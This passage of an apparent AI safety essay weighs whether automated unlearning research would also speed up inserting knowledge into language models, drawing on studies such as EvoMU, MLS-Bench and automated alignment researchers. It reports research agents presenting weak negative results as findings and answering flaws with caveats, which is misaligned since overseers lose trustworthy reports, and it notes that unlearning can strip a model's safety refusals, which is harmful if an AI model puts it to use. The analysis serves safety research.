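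Resetting weights also works only if enough of them matter to the deleted data and little else. For a skill such as finding software vulnerabilities, most of the important weights would probably fall into the contested group, which the method updates much more cautiously. Learning to recognize a new class of images also doesn't require rephrasing new knowledge or reasoning from it, the tasks on which most of the language-model methods did worst.

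## What automated unlearning research would carry over to adding capabilities

If removing knowledge from a model and writing knowledge into it are the same operation, a better way to remove a dangerous capability is also a better way to add a useful one. Much less carries over if the weights identified as storing the knowledge are the wrong ones to change, or if the place where knowledge is stored should be set during training. This matters more as AI systems do more of the research, because the argument from differential progress is that developers should speed up safety work relative to capability work, for example by giving AI systems the safety problems first. Removing dangerous capabilities looks like a good candidate for this priority, because a model that knows less about pathogens is less useful to an attacker and no better at anything else. It is a worse candidate if developers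 can use the same research to write new knowledge into models.

### A search for unlearning losses

An automated unlearning researcher would propose a rule for choosing or updating weights, apply it to a model, score the result and revise the rule. Unlearning suits this loop because each trial takes only a short fine-tuning run and can be scored directly on the forget and retain sets.

Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, built such a loop to search for loss functions:

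1. A small language model, Qwen3 4B, writes ten losses as short Python programs. Each loss may use only the average log-probabilities of the forget-set and retain-set answers, under the current model and under a reference model.
2. The system fine-tunes the target model with each loss, using LoRA, and averages a forgetting score and a utility score.
3. The language model receives the code, training history and results of the five best losses and writes five variants of each.
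4. It then writes ten variants of each of the three best losses from step 3.

A run tests 65 losses and takes 10 to 20 hours on two GPUs. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on the hazardous biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Loss | Biology accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 73 | 65 |
| NPO | 27 | 51 |
| SimNPO | 25 | 44 |
| Loss found for this task | 25 | 53 |
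| Loss found for fictitious authors, reused unchanged | 33 | 62 |

The new loss caused no more forgetting than SimNPO, but it did less damage. The same was true when a model had to forget 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors. Gradient difference had already erased the targeted answers, but its overlap with the right answers on the retain set was 0.42, compared with 0.90 for the new loss. So the automated search mainly improved retention, which continual learning also needs. Some of that improvement may be rehearsal, since the losses could train on retained questions. On general facts about the world, the two losses scored about the same (0.88 and 0.89).

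The loss found for fictitious authors did poorly on news articles and the Harry Potter books. If a loss doesn't carry over reliably from one unlearning task to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to insertion. Some of the randomly generated losses made the forget-set answers more likely, the opposite of unlearning, and the search discarded them. With the forgetting score reversed, the search might have kept them, but the result would only have been ordinary fine-tuning.

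Batorski and Swoboda also fine-tuned the unlearned models on a fifth of the biology forget set. The NPO and SimNPO models soon recovered, while the model trained with the new loss barely changed for about 800 steps. All three ended at similar levels. The delay is encouraging, but the selection score didn't include relearning, so the search didn't directly favor removing knowledge over suppressing it.

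EvoMU doesn't locate knowledge, because its loss functions can't use hidden states or gradients. No published experiment appears to have tested a method from automated unlearning research on knowledge insertion, so any claim about how much would carry over is an inference.

### What automated researchers have managed elsewhere

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a similar loop with much more freedom, using agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on one failure at a time, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about half an hour. None of the ten tasks was unlearning. The closest was privacy violation, where the aim was to stop a model from revealing or acting on personal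 information, whether or not the information remained in its weights.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that achieves 40%, 40% and 10% scores about 0.25, and a method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero. The geometric mean would be a useful safeguard in an unlearning loop, because with an ordinary average like EvoMU's, a loss that destroys the model (forgetting 1, utility 0) can score the same 0.5 as a loss that does nothing.

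The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement held on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the general capability check. The experiment is better evidence that agents can supply many promising methods cheaply than that they have better ideas than humans. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a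 human researcher.

The agents already use some localization techniques. Their jailbreak methods combined safety fine-tuning with edits to a direction in the model's activations that earlier research had linked to refusal. But when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalize. If an unlearning loop scored only one phrasing of a question, it would probably find methods that suppress answers to that phrasing.

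Agents have done much worse at research without a fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits per paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results, with overall ratings of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out design flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems on one of the papers. Two papers are a small sample, the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

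This matters for localization, where much of the disagreement is about how to interpret experiments. An agent working only to improve a leakage score would have no reason to notice, for example, that LACUNA lacked a control with random weights.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers both removing and adding capabilities, since its 140 tasks include unlearning and continual learning. Agents start with complete code for strong human baselines and must improve one component of a method. On each metric, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best agent averaged 36.0 across all areas, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods.

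| Area | Best human methods | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy learning (8 tasks, including unlearning) | 45.6 | 39.4 |
| Classical and adaptive learning (14 tasks, including continual learning) | 41.3 | 36.6 |

We can infer little about either task on its own from these averages, and the agents used models from early 2026. The continual-learning task is still interesting because it requires a better estimate of how much each weight matters to earlier tasks, and localization methods for unlearning need a similar estimate for the retain set. Lyu and colleagues also found that longer automated searches could keep improving the results an agent saw while results on hidden tests got worse.

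*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related worry about research that humans can't easily check. The results of such research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Unlearning scores protect against this less than they seem to, because they cover only known ways of getting knowledge back. An automated research loop could pass every relearning test in use today and still leave the knowledge in the weights.

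### Five products and their value for insertion

Automated unlearning research could produce better locating tools, disruption losses, weight-update rules, modular training methods and test sets with known storage locations. Some of these would be much more useful for inserting knowledge than others.

Knowing where a model stores its existing facts is of limited use for adding new ones. Better ways to contrast forget and retain sets could help more, because sparse memory finetuning already uses a similar contrast to choose which parameters to update. Better ways to find the layers where the model looks up facts could also help with correcting existing ones.

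Disruption losses, such as those used in RMU and NPO, give a model nothing new to learn. The part of these losses that protects retained knowledge could transfer, including whatever EvoMU found for that part, but continual learning researchers already rehearse old examples for the same purpose.

**Weight-update rules.** Unlearning and model editing overlap most here. If a rule accepts any target value, an editor can use it unchanged to write a new fact instead of a refusal. If automated research extended AlphaEdit to write ten times as many refusals without damaging other knowledge, editors would certainly try the new version on facts. It might work less well there, because a research loop rewarded only for removal can exploit the fact that one refusal suits every question, as query merging did. How much carries over would depend partly on whether the loop's score required a different answer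 for each edit.

Modular training methods such as GRAM, which produce a removable module, also suggest a way to add a domain, though settings chosen for clean removal would work less well for insertion. Each trial requires training a model from scratch, so iteration is slow.

LACUNA is a test set in which the location of the knowledge is known, so it would give an automated researcher a score for finding the right weights. Localization otherwise lacks such a score, and having one could considerably speed up work on tools for locating knowledge. An insertion researcher could use this kind of test set to see which stored knowledge a new fact disturbs. But LACUNA doesn't test reasoning from new facts, where insertion methods are weakest.

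| Product | Most reusable part | What developers have already | Likely value for insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating tools | Finding parameters that other text rarely uses | Adapters and reserved memory | Small to moderate |
| Disruption losses | Terms that protect retained knowledge | Rehearsal of old examples | Small |
| Weight-update rules | Writing a chosen value with little side effect | ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit | Large for facts, if the rule can write distinct answers |
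| Modular training | Modules that can be added or switched on | LoRA adapters | Moderate for whole domains |
| Known-location test sets | Measuring which knowledge a change disturbs | Ordinary tests of forgetting | Small and mostly indirect |

The last column is a judgment from the experiments on each method, since nobody has measured these effects directly.

### How much the overlap would cost

Unlearning and knowledge insertion both have to leave other knowledge intact, which is the main reason to take their overlap seriously. Catastrophic forgetting has been a problem in continual learning for decades, so a better way to retain knowledge, found through unlearning research, could be more useful to developers than the unlearning itself. A model that kept learning after release could pick up a company's procedures or correct outdated facts.

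Automated unlearning research could also speed up AI research. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* that many systems that search for better programs don't update the weights of the model proposing them, which may limit how far the systems can improve. If unlearning research solved part of that problem, it would speed up the capability work that supporters of differential progress most want to delay.

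The size of this effect depends on how much insertion research is happening anyway. Let H be the hours that go directly into insertion research and U the hours that go into unlearning. Let s be the value of an unlearning hour to insertion, as a fraction of an hour of direct work. If hours simply add up, unlearning research speeds up insertion by

$$\frac{sU}{H}$$

With invented values of H = 1,000, U = 100 and s = 0.2, the speed-up is 2%. If AI systems multiply the unlearning hours by 50 and leave insertion research alone, it rises to 100%. If they multiply both by 50, it stays at 2%. Unlearning research therefore gives insertion research a larger relative speed-up when it is automated first than when both are automated together, even though automating it first is meant to favour safety.

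*MLS-Bench* offers a way to estimate s. Researchers could let agents work on the unlearning task, apply the resulting weight scores to the continual-learning task, and compare them with scores from agents that spent the same time on continual learning.

Insertion research is already being automated, though, so H will change. Cheong and colleagues had Qwen3 8B devise instructions for turning a passage into training text. The system fine-tuned a copy of the model on each resulting text and asked it questions without showing it the passage. It then used the results to train the model to devise better instructions. The best version reached 45.1% accuracy, which beat a weaker set of human-written instructions but fell short of the 50.3% achieved by the best set. The model's ideas also soon became repetitive.

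This is the same loop as EvoMU's with a different score. A developer who wants to insert knowledge can run it without waiting for by-products of unlearning research. EvoMU ran on modest hardware, so similar searches may be within reach of small groups. Cheong and colleagues searched over training text and a few training settings, not over where in the weights to store the knowledge, and unlearning research offers little guidance on how to write good training text.

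Developers can also add knowledge through fine-tuning, adapters and retrieval, and much of what unlearning uses, including DEMix and AlphaEdit's projection, came from capability research. Barez and colleagues list knowledge editing among the tools that safety researchers have adopted for removing hazardous knowledge. Unlearning research could still contribute to insertion, but this history makes it less likely that progress on insertion depends on a breakthrough in unlearning.

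Unlearning methods can also make models more dangerous without adding any knowledge. Batorski and Swoboda warn that people could use such methods to remove safety behaviours. A model that no longer refuses requests may give dangerous help it was already capable of giving. This risk exists whether or not unlearning research carries over to insertion, and better insertion research elsewhere doesn't reduce it.

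Overall, the overlap seems to be a modest drawback. The case for a larger one depends mostly on new update rules protecting existing knowledge much better than current rules do, and on insertion research staying slow while unlearning research speeds up.

### What faster unlearning research would buy

Even a modest drawback needs a benefit to justify it, and the benefit of unlearning depends on what it can remove. Barez and colleagues consider privacy its most viable application, because a deletion request concerns specific, identifiable data. Dangerous capabilities are harder to specify, and many are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge supports both harmful and beneficial work. For example, writing secure software requires understanding how attackers break into it, so a model that has lost this understanding will also be worse at defence.

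Facts that follow from other facts are hard to remove, even when they are easy to specify. Suppose a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that the Space Needle is in Washington State. If the model still contains the facts that the building is in Seattle and that Seattle is in Washington State, it can infer the answer. The developer could remove one of those two facts, which takes away more than intended, or weaken the model's ability to reason, which makes it much less useful. The remaining option is to train the model not to combine these two facts while it reasons normally about everything else. This would be hard to do reliably, and a little more training might well undo it.

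The problem should get worse as models become better at reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) studies it directly by suppressing a model's knowledge of well-known algorithms and testing whether the model can recover them with different levels of hints. This study uses unlearning to measure a capability, which is another way unlearning research contributes to capability work.

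Removal can still be useful despite the critique. A laboratory protocol with many arbitrary details may be impossible to derive from general chemistry, and reconstructing what can be derived takes an attacker time and skill. Barez and colleagues also suggest removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how its developers train it, to test for misbehaviour that depends on that knowledge. Much of this knowledge consists of facts that few customers would miss.

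Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment. They use "alignment" to mean making a model follow human intentions and values, which often depend on context. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, even when someone deliberately tries to get around them. For example, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be off limits even to a user who gave a convincing educational reason.

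By this standard, the results on automated alignment research are weak evidence about removal. The agents trained models to behave better, often with preference data, and Siddiqui and colleagues say that such training mainly suppresses capabilities. A loop designed for capability control would need to score how hard it is to recover the capability, through fine-tuning as well as prompting. That score would take longer to compute than EvoMU's, but it would direct the search towards lasting removal. Lasting removal is less useful for insertion than better retention is.

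Siddiqui and colleagues don't expect unlearning to be sufficient on its own, so they recommend combining it with control over the training data and safeguards around the deployed system, such as input and output filters. The need for safeguards outside the weights is especially clear for agents. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that an agent may still hold unlearned information in its stored memory or retrieve it through a tool call. Developers can use the same two channels to give an agent new knowledge without changing its weights.
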